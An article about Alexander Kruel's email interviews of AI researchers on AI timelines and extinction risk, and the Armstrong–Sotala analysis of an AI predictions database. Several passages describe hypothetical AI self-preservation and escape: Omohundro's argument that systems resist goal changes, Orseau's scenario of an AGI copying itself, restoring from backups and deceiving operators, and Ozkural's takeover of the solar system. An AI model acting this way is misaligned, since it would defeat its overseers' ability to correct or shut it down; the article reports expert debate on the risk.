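# Alexander Kruel's AI expert interviews and the MIRI–FHI predictions database

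## Whom Kruel asked, and how he worded the questions

Between 2011 and 2013, Alexander Kruel, a contributor to the online forum LessWrong, emailed researchers in artificial intelligence (AI) and related fields to ask when AI would reach human level and whether it might cause human extinction. He published their answers under their names. Many of the answers that gave a date are in a database of AI predictions that Stuart Armstrong and Kaj Sotala analysed in 2012. The interviews were informal, and Kruel reworded his questions several times as answers and complaints came in, so two researchers who seem to disagree about a date may have answered different questions.

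Kruel wrote as XiXiDu on LessWrong, a community blog about human rationality that the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky founded in 2009. IIIM, an Icelandic research institute where one interviewee worked, introduced him in *Experts’ Answers to Kruel’s Questions on the Risks of AI* as a self-proclaimed transhumanist and skeptic. He had no professional standing in AI, and he said in his standard email that he was not a journalist and had no formal academic ties.

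Yudkowsky had also co-founded the Singularity Institute (SIAI or SI in writings of the time), a research group renamed the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) in 2013. A critic summarised its position in *Thoughts on the Singularity Institute (SI)* as the view that someone must develop a "Friendliness theory" before the first powerful general-purpose AI exists, so that the goals built into it are safe for people. The Future of Humanity Institute (FHI) at Oxford, which Nick Bostrom directed and where Armstrong worked, studied the same danger along with other threats to civilisation.

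Kruel wanted to find out whether academics knew about AI risk and what they thought of it. He said he could not judge the technical claims himself, so he relied on expert opinion. Yudkowsky could tell him anything about AI, he wrote, and he would have no way of checking it. He also wanted to make academics more aware of the risk. At the top of the published interviews, he wrote that he was contacting experts "to raise and estimate" academic awareness of it. An email meant to alert people to a danger is a poor way to find out whether they already see one, and much of the later argument over his wording is about this problem.

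### Who received the emails

Kruel wrote first to Marvin Minsky, one of the founders of AI research, who never replied. Kruel had asked LessWrong readers to help him with the letter. In his first draft, he quoted a textbook passage on the dangers of self-modifying programs, described MIRI's work, and asked whether Minsky agreed that AI risks "have to be taken very seriously". The revised drafts left all of this out.

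After Minsky, Kruel followed no sampling rule in choosing whom to ask, as he said when a reader raised the matter. He wrote to people who had many citations, a good reputation or a Wikipedia entry, and to people who had written relevant papers. He found others to write to by searching the web for terms such as "reinforcement learning" and "AIXI" (a mathematical model of an ideal general-purpose agent), following links from researchers' websites and taking suggestions from readers. He also accepted answers from people who offered them.

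Kruel thought that openly inviting people to suggest names showed he was not cherry-picking. The invitation offers some protection against his own preferences, but hardly any against those of the forum's members. A search for AIXI mostly turns up people who already see artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can take on any intellectual task, as a problem to work on now. When one reader wrote of being "afraid" of certain AGI researchers, Kruel asked for their names so that he could contact them.

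The group includes Nils Nilsson of Stanford, another founder of the field, and Shane Legg, a co-founder of the AI company DeepMind. It also includes the mathematician Timothy Gowers, the statistician Larry Wasserman and the historian Richard Carrier, none of whom worked mainly on AI.

Sources differ slightly on how many people Kruel interviewed and when the series ended. AI Impacts, a research project on AI forecasting, counted 37 interviewees in *Kruel AI Interviews* (2014) and thought the series had "probably" ended in 2012. The published interviews name 36. In *XiXiDu's AI Risk Interview Series* (2020), Gyrodiot dated the series from 2011 to 2013 and listed six interviews, with eight people, that Kruel never cross-posted to LessWrong. The later end date looks right. The edit log of LessWrong's *Interview series on risks from AI* shows that the interviews with Gowers and the computer scientist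 Matt Mahoney were added after a link to a "MIRI blog post", and the institute adopted that name only in 2013. The extra person in AI Impacts' count may be Daniel Burfoot, an AI researcher who answered Kruel's questions only in a comment thread, but that is a guess.

No count of the emails Kruel sent has been found, so the response rate is unknown. He printed eleven anonymous replies from researchers who declined to answer or did not want their answers published. One was a roboticist who preferred not to speculate. Another could not take part because of company policy. A third supported asking for probabilities, but only from experts on the subject, and did not claim to be one. The last of the eleven called speculation about AI a waste of time, saying the field would be stuck until someone comparable to Newton or Einstein made a conceptual breakthrough.

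These refusals may have made the published dates earlier than those the whole group Kruel contacted would have given, which would be selection bias. A researcher who believes that human-level AI waits on an unforeseeable discovery will find it harder to name a year than one who believes that current methods lead there.

Respondents could also see what others had said, because the standard email listed the people Kruel had already interviewed and their answers were online. Brandon Rohrer of Sandia National Laboratories told Kruel he had been enjoying them, and Peter Bentley of University College London wrote that he agreed with Pat Hayes, an AI researcher from the previous batch. So the answers are not fully independent of one another. They do seem to be a reliable record of what each person wrote. Kruel asked respondents to check the published text and said he had corrected typing errors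 only about twice. One of those corrections introduced a mistake into a sentence by the computer scientist John Tromp, and Kruel posted a notice about it.

### How the questions changed

The earliest published set had no question about dates. On 15 June 2011 Kruel, as XiXiDu (2011), in *Q&A with Jürgen Schmidhuber on risks from AI*, printed the replies of a prominent Swiss-based AI researcher to five questions. They covered:

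- the probability that "badly done AI" would wipe out humanity;
- the probability that an AI at or below human level would improve itself to "massive superhuman intelligence" within hours or days;
- whether it was important to work out how to make AI "provably friendly" before building AGI;
- how aware the AI community was of the risks;
- how those risks compared with other threats to human survival.

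A question about dates was already in use, because Burfoot answered one in the comments under the same interview. His last figure was the year by which he saw an 80% chance, while later respondents gave a year for 90%. He also answered a question about how much money MIRI needed. Later versions asked how much money the world needed to spend on reducing AI risk and didn't name MIRI.

Kruel sent the next set of questions to the first large batches of researchers and began with the timeline question. He asked by what year they would assign a 10%, 50% and 90% chance to "roughly human-level machine intelligence", assuming that no global catastrophe halted progress. A full reply consists of three years, here called a 10/50/90 answer. An explanatory note added the conditions of no wars, no disasters, and favourable politics and economics. A respondent who expected disruption would give later dates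 without these conditions. Kevin Korb, a computer scientist at Monash University, told Kruel that the assumptions were unrealistic.

The extinction question was also conditional. Kruel wrote it as P(human extinction | badly done AI), where "badly done" meant an AGI that could modify itself and that nobody had proved to be non-dangerous. Respondents had to assume that someone had built such a machine, so anyone who answered "low" because it was centuries away was not answering the question. A reader suggested splitting each conditional question in two, with one part about the probability of the assumption and the other about what would follow from it, but the extinction question is still a single question in the final version.

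Kruel added a question, suggested by a reader named Steve Rayhawk, about whether respondents knew the formal theories of optimal AI, such as AIXI. Rayhawk wanted to see whether people who knew these theories had different opinions about risk. He also hoped the question would make respondents pause if they pictured AI only as better versions of existing machine-learning programs. He acknowledged that the question might lead respondents in this way, and that a scientific survey would have to control for that.

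The four numbered interview posts, which contain most of the series, use several versions of the questions. One of the 22 researchers in them, Alan Bundy, did not answer the questions directly. The other 21 divide as follows.

| Respondents | What the timeline question asked about | What the safety question asked about |
|---|---|---|
| Rohrer, Finin, Hayes, Nilsson, Bentley, Plaisted, Levesque, Uther, Pape, Loveland | "Roughly human-level machine intelligence" | Making AI "provably friendly" |
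| Wang, Hall, Cohen, Gacs, Ozkural, Orseau, Loosemore | AI roughly as good as humans at science, mathematics, engineering and programming | Making AI "provably friendly" |
| Korb, Tromp, Dyer, Anderson | AI roughly as good as humans at science, mathematics, engineering and programming | Researching the risks |

The phrase "human-level" caused the most trouble. Hayes rejected it as meaningless because machines are better than people in some respects and worse in others. Leo Pape, who worked in Schmidhuber's group, took it to require a body. Nilsson substituted his own test, the ability to do around 80% of human jobs. Kruel first tried "human-level efficient cross-domain optimization competence", LessWrong's term for skill at reaching goals in many fields with limited resources. William Uther, who answered both this set of questions and the older one, found "automated science" much clearer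 to ask about than human-level AGI. Kruel then settled on the four named skills. A reader of his *Q&A with experts on risks from AI 3* thought dropping "human-level" had improved the answers a lot.

The new wording describes a narrower machine, which needs no body and need not do most jobs. Two people could give dates centuries apart without disagreeing, if one meant Pape's embodied machine and the other meant an AI that can do mathematics and write programs. AI Impacts described the timeline questions as "something similar to" the final wording and took medians across the full numerical answers. This is reasonable for a rough summary, but it combines dates for different kinds of machine.

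Kruel later inserted "(or better, perhaps unevenly)" after "as good as humans". A reader had pointed out that "roughly as good" seems to require a machine to match people in every skill at once, and that respondents were right to object to such an odd coincidence. The insertion makes human level a minimum, so a machine that is far better than people at mathematics and only equal to them at engineering now qualifies. A consistent respondent should therefore give the same date as before or an earlier one. None of the 21 researchers in the table saw this wording. It appears in the final version, and the edit history of XiXiDu's *Interview Series On Risks From AI* shows the text before and after the change.

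The change to the safety question took more argument. A reader doubted that researchers would understand "provably friendly". Kruel first replied that he was most interested in how they would interpret it, and that introducing them to the concept was important too. Another reader suggested asking how important it would be to make AI safe, supposing that dangerous AI would become possible in 100 years. Kruel objected that this was like asking people how important their lives were to them. He said it would produce the desired answer, but the real dispute was over whether the supposition was true. He eventually asked how important it was "to research risks" from AI capable of radical self-modification before trying to build such an AI.

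Answers to the old and new wordings should be counted separately. Under the old wording, a researcher could say no because AI posed no danger, or because nobody can prove any machine safe. Pei Wang, an AGI researcher at Temple University, gave the second reason and asked whether the Wright brothers should have had to prove aeroplanes safe before building one. A low rating under the new wording comes closer to a judgement about the danger itself.

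Korb's answers prompted Kruel to add "within 100 years" to the extinction question. Korb had observed that the probability of human extinction "sometime or other is 1", so a question without a time limit made little sense. Earlier respondents had to choose their own period. Nilsson gave a figure for the current century, while Donald Loveland, a retired specialist in automated theorem proving, gave one for "ultimately", so we can tell almost nothing from the two figures about how far they disagreed.

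### The dispute over the project

Some LessWrong readers feared that the emails would do damage. When Kruel offered to send Schmidhuber a follow-up question, he remarked that the worst outcome would be a refusal for lack of time. Carl Shulman, a researcher on AI risk, disagreed. He thought a short, unsolicited email from a layman might be a researcher's first encounter with the subject, and that a bad impression could interfere with more careful discussion later, such as the academic book Bostrom was writing. Another reader called the letter "wacky" and its style crankish, and a commenter on *Reply to Yvain on ‘The Futility of Intelligence’* wrote that the campaign was almost certainly doing more harm than good.

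Kruel replied that nobody could put these questions to many researchers without sounding a little wacky. He said he had never claimed to represent MIRI, but he had consulted it about how to answer researchers, and its executive director, Luke Muehlhauser, had listed the interviews among useful things for volunteers to do. An editor of LessWrong's wiki added the words "unreflective, poorly thought-out" to the description of the series, but they were later removed. On the wiki's talk page, *Talk:Interview series on risks from AI*, Kruel answered that he had twice asked the community to refine the questions, had changed them both times, and considered them "neutral and to the point".

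The drafts support Kruel's claim that he took care. His claim to neutrality is harder to accept, at least for the early versions, which referred to "badly done AI" and assumed that friendliness could be proved. The published replies show little of the feared damage. Bentley found the discussion "a little silly", but Nilsson called LessWrong's goals extremely important, and several people who declined were friendly about it. However, researchers annoyed by the email would have been the least likely to reply.

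The way forum readers responded was a separate problem. They often treated the answers as errors to correct, and one reader complained of a "complete lack of charity" towards people who almost certainly knew more about machine learning than their critics. Respondents noticed, and one told Kruel that, given the comments, he might decide against posting anything.

A more substantive complaint came from a reader who thought that the early respondents, except Nilsson, did not know the main argument for the risk, and that their answers on extinction therefore carried little information. The argument, which Steve Omohundro set out in 2008 in *The Basic AI Drives*, is that a capable system with almost any goal will tend to protect itself, gather resources and resist changes to its goal, because doing so helps it reach that goal.

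Kruel doubted that reading the paper would have changed the experts' minds, since he took AI risk more seriously than they did and still found the paper unconvincing. He called it tautological, because anyone who starts with a machine that pursues every goal to its logical extreme and can improve itself explosively has already assumed the conclusion. That is a fair challenge to Omohundro's premise, but it does not answer the complaint. Hayes, for instance, dismissed the danger by arguing that a machine would have no emotional stance towards people, but Omohundro's argument does not depend on it having one. Some of the answers about extinction are therefore first reactions to a short email, from people who had not encountered the argument they were rejecting.

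Kruel sided with the experts where they disagreed with MIRI, but he thought the institute's work important enough that he had donated to it a few times. He thought that most researchers wanted to build tools for people and had little interest in autonomous agents. If self-improving machines that took over the planet to protect their goals were feasible at all, he expected them to come after a long series of earlier designs, with no sudden leap. He expected automated scientists that could force discoveries in biology and nanotechnology to arrive well before that, and he considered their use by hostile people the greater risk.

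## What the researchers answered on timelines and extinction

Twenty of Kruel's respondents gave dates for all three probabilities of human-level AI. Using Luke Muehlhauser's spreadsheet, AI Impacts reported median dates of 2025 for a 10% chance, 2035 for 50% and 2070 for 90%. Each median was calculated separately, so there may be no respondent who gave all three dates. The last two dates are much further apart than the first two, as one would expect, because AI could be delayed almost without limit but could not arrive before the present.

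Twelve complete answers follow, in order of their middle date.

| Respondent | 10% | 50% | 90% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Richard Loosemore, AGI researcher | 2015 | 2020 | 2025 |
| Monica Anderson, founder of an AI start-up | 2020 | 2026 | 2034 |
| Abram Demski, doctoral student working on AGI | 2017 | 2027 | 2062 |
| Shane Legg, DeepMind | 2018 | 2028 | 2050 |
| J. Storrs Hall, independent scientist and author | 2020 | 2030 | 2040 |
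| Eray Ozkural, computer scientist | 2025 | 2030 | 2045 |
| Pei Wang, Temple University | 2020 | 2030 | 2050 |
| Laurent Orseau, AGI researcher | 2017 | 2032 | 2100 |
| Nils Nilsson, Stanford (for 80% of human jobs) | 2030 | 2050 | 2100 |
| Brandon Rohrer, Sandia National Laboratories | 2032 | 2052 | 2072 |
| Tim Finin, University of Maryland (gave 20, 100 and 200 years) | about 2032 | about 2112 | about 2212 |
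| Kevin Korb, Monash University | 2050 | 2200 | 2500 |

These twelve tend to give early dates, with medians of 2020, 2030 and 2056. If all twelve are among AI Impacts' twenty, at least six of the other eight must have put the 50% date at 2035 or later.

Few respondents claimed much precision. Rohrer called his answers wild guesses, and Demski said that he had doubled and halved his estimates within the past few minutes. In a post of 31 December 2011, Legg described his forecast as a log-normal distribution, a lopsided curve with a long tail of late dates, with a mean of 2028 and a mode (the likeliest single year) of 2025. The dates he gave Kruel are 7, 17 and 39 years from 2011. They roughly fit a log-normal curve, which requires the ratios between successive numbers to be equal, since each is about 2.3 or 2.4 times the one before. But a curve with the mean and mode in his post would reach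 90% in the later 2030s, more than a decade before the 2050 he gave Kruel, so even his last date was rather loose.

Some researchers gave a rough model of what was still missing. Demski put most of his probability between 2020 and 2030 because he expected computers powerful enough to simulate a brain to be widely available by then. Ozkural assumed that the right program would exist by 2035 and would need about ten years of training, which gave him 2045. Orseau hoped that researchers would know by 2025 that they had built the core of an AGI, and thought it would then need between 5 and 20 years of learning to reach human level in most fields. Anderson expected a program to understand language as well as a 14-year-old well before any machine could do science, and gave 2014, 2018 and 2022 for the language milestone.

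Daniel Burfoot, who answered in the comments under XiXiDu's interview with Jürgen Schmidhuber, thought AI needed three to seven "fundamental innovations", meaning advances on the scale of information theory, and that one arrived about every 25 years. From this he estimated a 10% chance by 2050 and a 50% chance by 2150, with 80% by 2300 because he expected the pace to halve after 2150. Three innovations take 75 years at that rate and seven take 175, so his dates work only if the count starts around 1975, presumably because he thought one or two had already happened. Another commenter asked why the rate should be constant when research output was growing exponentially. A constant rate would require innovations to become harder to find as fast as research grew, and the commenter saw no reason to expect that.

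A commenter in the same thread suggested that people who work on AGI might favour the next few decades because they can estimate how long the techniques they know will take to develop, and they assume no others will ever exist. They would then expect AI either within a few decades or not for a very long time. Orseau's answer fits this pattern, with 68 years between his 50% and 90% dates, but Loosemore's does not, because his first and last dates are only ten years apart.

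### Answers without a full set of dates

The medians leave out everyone who gave only part of an answer, and those people mostly expected AI later. Donald Loveland thought a machine might pass a simple version of the Turing test (holding a conversation that people cannot tell from a human's) in perhaps 20 years. He put a 50% chance of machines that could fully replace people more than 100 years away, and a 90% chance 200 years away. Peter Gacs, a computation theorist, gave only a 90% date, at least 80 years away. Michael Dyer, a language processing specialist, thought the futurist Ray Kurzweil's prediction of human-level AI before the middle of the century was at least 50 years too early. Leo Pape expected his embodied machine to take several hundred years. AI Impacts noted that MIRI's dataset includes seven more interview answers with enough detail to use, but its medians of 2025, 2035 and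 2070 cover only the twenty full answers.

John Tromp would not predict beyond his own lifetime, which he expected to last about 40 more years. He thought computers would master only well-defined, specialised tasks in that time, because science and engineering require too much understanding of the world and interaction with other people. His answer implies a later date than most of the forecasts in the table.

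Others objected to the question itself. Peter Bentley said that "human-level intelligence" had little meaning, since every living species is good at solving the problems of its own niche. He argued that an artificial brain would resemble ours only if it had a similar evolutionary history, and would otherwise be clever in different areas. William Uther pointed out that computers already beat people at chess and data mining, but no robot could tidy a child's bedroom. Pat Hayes also rejected the phrase, but said that if it meant an accurate imitation of a person, such a machine would never be built, because the task was nearly impossible and nobody needed one. Paul Cohen of the University of Arizona likewise saw little reason to want a fully autonomous machine scientist, and expected a few more decades of assistants that did parts of the work.

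Hector Levesque and David Plaisted answered the timeline question without giving a date. Levesque wrote "No idea", and Plaisted said only that human-level AI always comes later than people expect. Schmidhuber and Stan Franklin, a computer scientist at the University of Memphis, answered the earliest set of questions, which did not include one about dates.

Early versions of Kruel's questions asked for a milestone after which human-level AI would follow within five years. Some researchers who would not name a year did name a milestone. Levesque chose reading comprehension at the level of a 10-year-old, and Finin chose a well-designed, open-ended Turing test. Legg thought AI would be close once a machine could learn a very wide range of games from raw sensory input and carry over what it learned from one game to another. Loveland suggested, with three question marks, a program that won the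 quiz show *Jeopardy!* purely by learning. Burfoot chose a program that beat a chess master without having been designed to play chess. Rohrer thought human-level AI would be about 20 years away once a robot could learn from experience in a complex, unstructured setting. Hayes, Demski and Nilsson named no milestone. Nilsson expected AI to need many technologies, though he thought that Andrew Ng and Geoffrey Hinton, among others, were on the right track with deep networks modelled on the brain's cortex.

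### The chance of extinction

AI Impacts concluded that most respondents seemed to find extinction from human-level AI implausible. It cited eleven abridged answers, which it called an arbitrary selection. These omit Legg and Loveland, who gave the highest figures. The conclusion still holds when they are included, but the range of answers is far wider. Kruel asked everyone in the table except Legg to assume a self-modifying AI that nobody had proved safe. He asked Legg about "badly done AI" without defining the term.

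| Respondent | Chance of extinction | Period or meaning the respondent gave |
|---|---|---|
| Hayes | Zero | None |
| Anderson | 0.00% | None |
| Nilsson | 0.01% | During the current century |
| Finin | 0.1% | None |
| Demski | 0.1% | None; a "very rough" figure |
| Rohrer | Under 1% | None |
| Gacs | Near 1% | None |
| Legg | "Maybe 5%, maybe 50%" | Within a year of something like human-level AI |
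| Loveland | 95% | Ultimately, including replacement through evolution |

Legg and Loveland were describing different scenarios. Legg meant a disaster soon after a particular invention, and he said nobody had a good estimate of its probability. He called AI his "number 1 risk for this century", with an engineered pathogen close behind. Loveland thought people were safe from an AI takeover this century. His 95% was for a slow process in which artificial minds surpass humans and eventually replace them.

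Demski was the only one of the nine to show his working. He described a disaster that needed five things to be true of the machine, and gave each a rough probability: it has long-term goals of its own (0.1), it has not been socialised (0.1), it finds spare computing power on the internet (0.9), its goal implies human extinction (0.5) and it has no equally capable peers (0.1). Their product is 0.00045, which he rounded up to 0.001 to allow for other routes to extinction. His final estimate went up tenfold after a reader spotted an extra factor of 0.1 in his first version.

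Demski acknowledged that anyone who lists conditions that might reduce a risk and multiplies them together will get a smaller number with each one added. He wondered whether he had found more of these conditions because he had been looking for them. Some years earlier, Eliezer Yudkowsky had asked him on the phone whether he would publish the correct logic for AI if he found it. Demski said yes, and Yudkowsky declined to work with him because of the danger. Afterwards, Demski wrote up a risk estimate that barely justified carrying on.

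Many respondents avoided numbers. Schmidhuber's answer was "Low for the next few months". Franklin called the probability tiny but said the harm would be so great that the expected loss was hard to estimate. He also asked Kruel to warn readers that his replies were half-baked. Wang thought it made little sense to speak of probability here. IIIM, the employer of the AI researcher Kristinn Thorisson, wrote that his and John Laird's answers had helped dispel concerns and misconceptions about AI, but its summary gave no figure.

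### Why most of them were not alarmed

Uther thought AI researchers were making tools. He wrote that they worked on "artificial intelligence, not artificial self-motivation", and that an off switch was easy to build in. If somebody released a machine intent on killing everyone, he expected the rest of the world to destroy it quickly. Anderson thought that any intelligence must make mistakes in a complicated world, so people with pitchforks and last year's AI could always unplug the latest one.

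Orseau argued against relying on an off switch, because an AGI could copy itself, restore itself from backups and break into secure systems by deceiving the people who ran them. He thought it could therefore gain more power than humanity without being more intelligent. He still thought the risk of extinction would be low as long as people took it seriously, because neither side would want to start a dangerous fight if they could compromise.

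Ozkural agreed that a machine that solved scientific problems on request needed no goals of its own and was not a great worry. He was much more pessimistic about autonomous agents. He suggested that an agent built to learn as much as possible might take over the solar system for computing power and then spread through the galaxy. He did not believe that anyone could design safeguards against a mind smarter than all of humanity, so he advised against building one. He and Uther disagreed mostly about whether other people would follow that advice.

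Asked about making AI "provably friendly", Franklin and Pape both replied that proof belongs to mathematics, and Pape added that nobody could prove how even today's simplest machines would behave. Hall compared the demand to requiring proof from a baby's DNA that it would never sin before allowing it to be born. Wang made similar comparisons with aeroplanes and children, and argued that an adaptive system's behaviour depends heavily on its experience, so people would have to educate an AI to be friendly. Some forum readers thought these replies missed the point, because they understood the aim as proving something narrower, such as that an AI would keep its original goals however much it rewrote itself. This is a better reply to Franklin and Pape than to Wang, because proving that goals stay fixed is little help if they come from experience.

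Legg and Demski thought that working out how to make AI safe before trying to build it was the wrong order. Legg called it a chicken-and-egg problem, saying that nobody can make a thing safe before understanding how it will work. A reader replied that researchers could study a range of designs and check that they were safe before building any of them.

Schmidhuber thought proof would be useless even if it were possible. He wrote in the XiXiDu interview that once someone published a working recipe for self-improving AI, many users would give it different goals, and competition for physical resources would decide which survived. The survivors would then define which values had been good. One reader was shocked that he did not conclude that nobody should publish the recipe.

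Dyer and Loveland also expected machines to dominate, and saw this as a stage in evolution. Dyer was certain of it, and thought humans would survive only if their "robot masters" kept some of them. He thought space travel required synthetic beings because biological ones are too closely adapted to their own planets. Gacs also expected humans to lose their importance, but thought nobody would then need to eradicate them. His argument does not address the danger Ozkural described, in which a machine destroys people incidentally while using their resources.

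Loosemore's position was the most unusual. He called safety research "absolutely essential" but not difficult, and blamed MIRI and FHI for sticking to techniques that made it impossible. He rejected the extinction question because he thought nobody using a design with unstable motives could build a machine intelligent enough to be dangerous. He also expected human-level AI by about 2020 and was nearly certain that, if well built, it could quickly make itself vastly superhuman. His confidence therefore depends entirely on the claim that unsafe designs do not work, which he asserted in his answers without giving an argument.

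In the XiXiDu interview, Kruel paraphrased replies from four other researchers without naming them. One thought the people at MIRI were intelligent and well-meaning but naive about human thinking. Another accepted that an AI could in principle take over the world, but thought people were much more likely to destroy themselves by other means first. A third was most worried that people would lose their mental abilities by relying on AI, as they were already losing the ability to read maps.

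### How fast a machine might improve itself

Kruel also asked for the probability that a human-level AI would make itself vastly superhuman within hours, days or five years. Nilsson answered 5%, 50% and 90%. Hayes said zero, Finin gave 1% even for five years, and Burfoot gave 3%.

Orseau expected slow progress. He compared the machine to a human brain copied onto a computer. If there were an easy way to improve the software, he thought, natural selection would probably have found it. The hardware would improve only at the pace of Moore's law, the regular doubling of the number of components on a chip. Ozkural doubted that speed would help much, since an exponential increase in computing power might yield only a linear increase in intelligence. He gave a 10% chance to a machine becoming a thousand times faster within five years.

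Schmidhuber put the chance of self-improvement within hours or days at "High for the next few decades", because he believed his group had nearly built the means to do it. He pointed to his Gödel machine, a design for a program that may rewrite any part of itself once it has proved that the change is useful. A related program by Marcus Hutter is guaranteed to solve any well-defined problem almost as fast as the best possible method, apart from a fixed amount of extra time. A reader objected that this extra time can still be longer than the age of the universe. Schmidhuber conceded that it was not negligible for many real problems, so his theory falls well short of supporting his forecast.

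Demski's answer depended on whether the machine could get more processing power. He put all three probabilities very near zero if it could not, and at 1%, 5% and 90% if it could copy itself or find more. Kruel's question specified a fast internet connection but did not say whether the machine could use other computers. Korb expected runaway improvement if people built AI by understanding intelligence, but put the probability of rapid self-improvement at about zero if they merely copied a brain in fine detail. Legg thought that the machine's builders would probably take it well past human level before it began to improve itself. After that, he thought progress might be very fast or impossible.

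### Nilsson's figures

Several readers found Nilsson's answers hard to reconcile. He gave AI a 50% chance of arriving by 2050 and a 90% chance of becoming superhuman within five years of arriving, but put the chance of human extinction this century at 0.01%.

He thought superhuman machines were very unlikely to cause human extinction, but how unlikely depends on how he read the question. If he ignored its condition and gave the overall chance of extinction from AI, his other answers imply at least a 45% chance of superhuman machines by 2055 (0.5 × 0.9). To keep the overall chance at 0.01%, the chance that those machines would then kill everyone by 2100 could be no more than about 1 in 4,500. If he answered the question as written, he gave a 1 in 10,000 chance of extinction from an AI that nobody had proved safe.

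Some readers replied that Nilsson's employment test, doing around 80% of human jobs, removed the conflict. He used the same test to measure superhuman intelligence, and a machine could pass it without having goals of its own. One reader argued that researchers trying to automate production would build systems that filled orders for paperclips without trying to maximise the number of paperclips in existence. Another reader was less sure what the test measured, because it might count "hold this door open" as a job and it was unclear whether a rare occupation should count as much as a common one.

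The reply works if the machines stay within the jobs people give them. But those jobs could include programming and AI research, and a machine that rewrites itself to become superhuman within five years is presumably good at both. Nilsson may have expected people to deal with the danger in time. He wanted slightly more spending on safety at first and vastly more as AGI approached, and he thought awareness of the risk was too low. He was more worried about global warming and terrorists with nuclear weapons than about AI.

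## The predictions database and Armstrong and Sotala's 2012 analysis

In their 2012 conference paper *How We're Predicting AI—or Failing To*, Stuart Armstrong of FHI and Kaj Sotala of MIRI analysed 95 predictions of when human-level AI would arrive and concluded that experts' dates were no better than other people's. Part of the paper's conclusion depends on a misread spreadsheet column, an error that became known only in 2016.

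MIRI commissioned and paid for the data. Jonathan Wang and Brian Potter searched the literature and gathered 257 predictions made since 1950, which Sotala then sorted into categories. The definition of a prediction was broad enough to include the argument that computers cannot think because they have no bodies, since people could infer from it what not to expect. Armstrong could interpret only 95 of the 257 as giving a date for human-level AI.

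Some of Kruel's interviews are in the database, but it is unclear how many were there in 2012. AI Impacts counted 27 of his respondents in its own version, which had 65 entries according to its *MIRI AI Predictions Dataset*, so Kruel's emails produced about two-fifths of the entries. AI Impacts classed 10 of the 27 as AGI researchers, 13 as other AI researchers, one as a futurist and three as none of these. However, it had deleted some of the original entries and added others, and neither AI Impacts nor Armstrong and Sotala reported how many of the 27 were among the original 95.

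### How Armstrong reduced each prediction to one year

Armstrong gave each timeline prediction a median AI date, a single year to represent it in the analysis. He published his rules with the data, as Armstrong explained in *AI timeline prediction data*:

- If someone gave a year with a 50% chance, he used that year.
- If someone gave a range, he used its midpoint, rounded down.
- If the source was a survey or another collection of expert opinions, he used the median expert's date and counted the whole collection as one prediction.
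- If someone predicted AI below or above human level and gave no other date, he used that date without adjusting it.

He thought the last rule would do little harm, because the list had few predictions of subhuman or superhuman AI, and about as many of one as of the other. Phrases such as "within thirty years" were harder to classify because they can describe either a range or a deadline, so he read extracts from the sources to decide. AI Impacts pointed out that people who say AI will come "in about 100 years" and "within about 100 years" probably mean much the same thing, but the midpoint rule could put their predictions 50 years apart.

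Armstrong called the process somewhat subjective and encouraged readers to make their own estimates from a copy of the data that omitted his. One entry was his own 2007 prediction that AI would arrive in 2207. He no longer stood by it, and the paper cites it as an example of a date based only on the predictor's feelings.

Ten of Kruel's respondents illustrate the rules. The time to AI for each is the number of years from the interview, in 2011 for Shane Legg and 2012 for the others, to the respondent's 50% year. It is 17 years for Legg, 18 each for Pei Wang, J. Storrs Hall and Eray Ozkural, and 20 for Laurent Orseau. All five fall between 16 and 25 years, the range that Armstrong and Sotala found most popular. Richard Loosemore (8 years), Monica Anderson (14), Nils Nilsson (38), Donald Loveland (at least 100) and Kevin Korb (188) fall outside it. The ten are examples rather than a sample,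 so the even split is not evidence about experts in general.

Loveland would be inside the band if the coder had used his estimate for a simple Turing test instead. Armstrong did not separate predictions by what people meant by AI. He presented the work at a MIRI conference in a talk, *How We're Predicting AI* (2012). When an audience member asked about this, he said he had kept anything "in the vicinity of an AGI" because he had so little data.

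A single year also leaves out how unsure people were. Legg's 10% and 90% dates were 2018 and 2050, and Nilsson's were 2030 and 2100, so both thought AI could well arrive between 2030 and 2050. Armstrong's rules reduce these ranges to two single years, 22 years apart, which makes the forecasts look like they simply disagree.

### Why experts might predict AI badly

Before turning to the data, Armstrong and Sotala argued that nobody should expect experts to be good at predicting when AI will arrive. They relied on research by the psychologist James Shanteau and others, which found that experts do well when a task repeats, when they can break it into parts, when they have objective ways to analyse it and when others accept that they will make some errors. The most important condition is feedback, preferably immediate. A weather forecaster knows by the next day whether it rained, but someone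 who predicts AI in 2040 may never learn whether their reasoning was sound. They thought that only the tolerance of errors clearly applied to AI timelines.

Armstrong and Sotala thought that experts could make better predictions by splitting the problem up, building a model or making shorter-term predictions as a check. Some did, but "a surprisingly large number" did not.

Their other theoretical argument was that predictability depends on the kind of progress being forecast. They used "grind" for progress that comes from enough people working for long enough, and "insight" for progress that needs a new idea. People can predict grind fairly well, as when a studio estimates how long a video game will take to finish, but insight is much harder to predict. Their example was the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about prime numbers. They said that mathematicians seldom try to predict when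 someone will solve such a problem, and that the conjecture's age suggested a solution was probably not close. They expected AI to be harder still to predict if it depended on insights, because mathematicians working on the Riemann hypothesis at least knew exactly what they had to prove.

Armstrong and Sotala complained that many forecasters treated AI as grind without justifying it. A typical argument was that AI would arrive in the year computers matched the brain's processing power. Moore's law may give that year, but it does not explain how anyone would turn the computing power into intelligence. Among Kruel's respondents, Abram Demski relied partly on this kind of reasoning. Daniel Burfoot allowed for insights but assumed they came at a steady rate, the assumption Armstrong and Sotala warned against.

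Armstrong and Sotala made an exception for whole brain emulation, which means scanning a human brain and running a copy on a computer. They thought its supporters had split it into steps and made a good case that it needed only sustained work. Even so, when Armstrong's colleague Anders Sandberg simulated possible arrival dates under three scenarios, the results covered the whole century. Armstrong argued in his talk that other timelines should be at least as uncertain. He gave his own 80% range as "something like 5 to 100 years", or roughly 2017 to 2112.

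This is a good argument for distrusting any precise date, but Armstrong and Sotala still needed the data to show that experts are no better than journalists, who also get no feedback and know less about the subject.

### What they found in the dates

The predictions varied widely. Experts often differed by fifty years, and seven predictions were for dates after 2100. Armstrong and Sotala took this as strong evidence that experts were not predicting well.

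They then tested two popular explanations. One was the Maes-Garreau law, which Kevin Kelly, an editor of *Wired* magazine, formulated in 2007. It holds that people predict AI will arrive near the end of their own lives, in time to save them from death. Armstrong and Sotala could estimate the predictor's lifespan in 55 cases, and only 12 of those predictions (22%) were within five years of the expected death. An earlier count in Armstrong's August 2012 LessWrong post, *AI timeline predictions*, found 6 of 37. Sotala reported in the comments that, if everyone lived to about 80, 31 of 65 predictions put AI within the predictor's lifetime.

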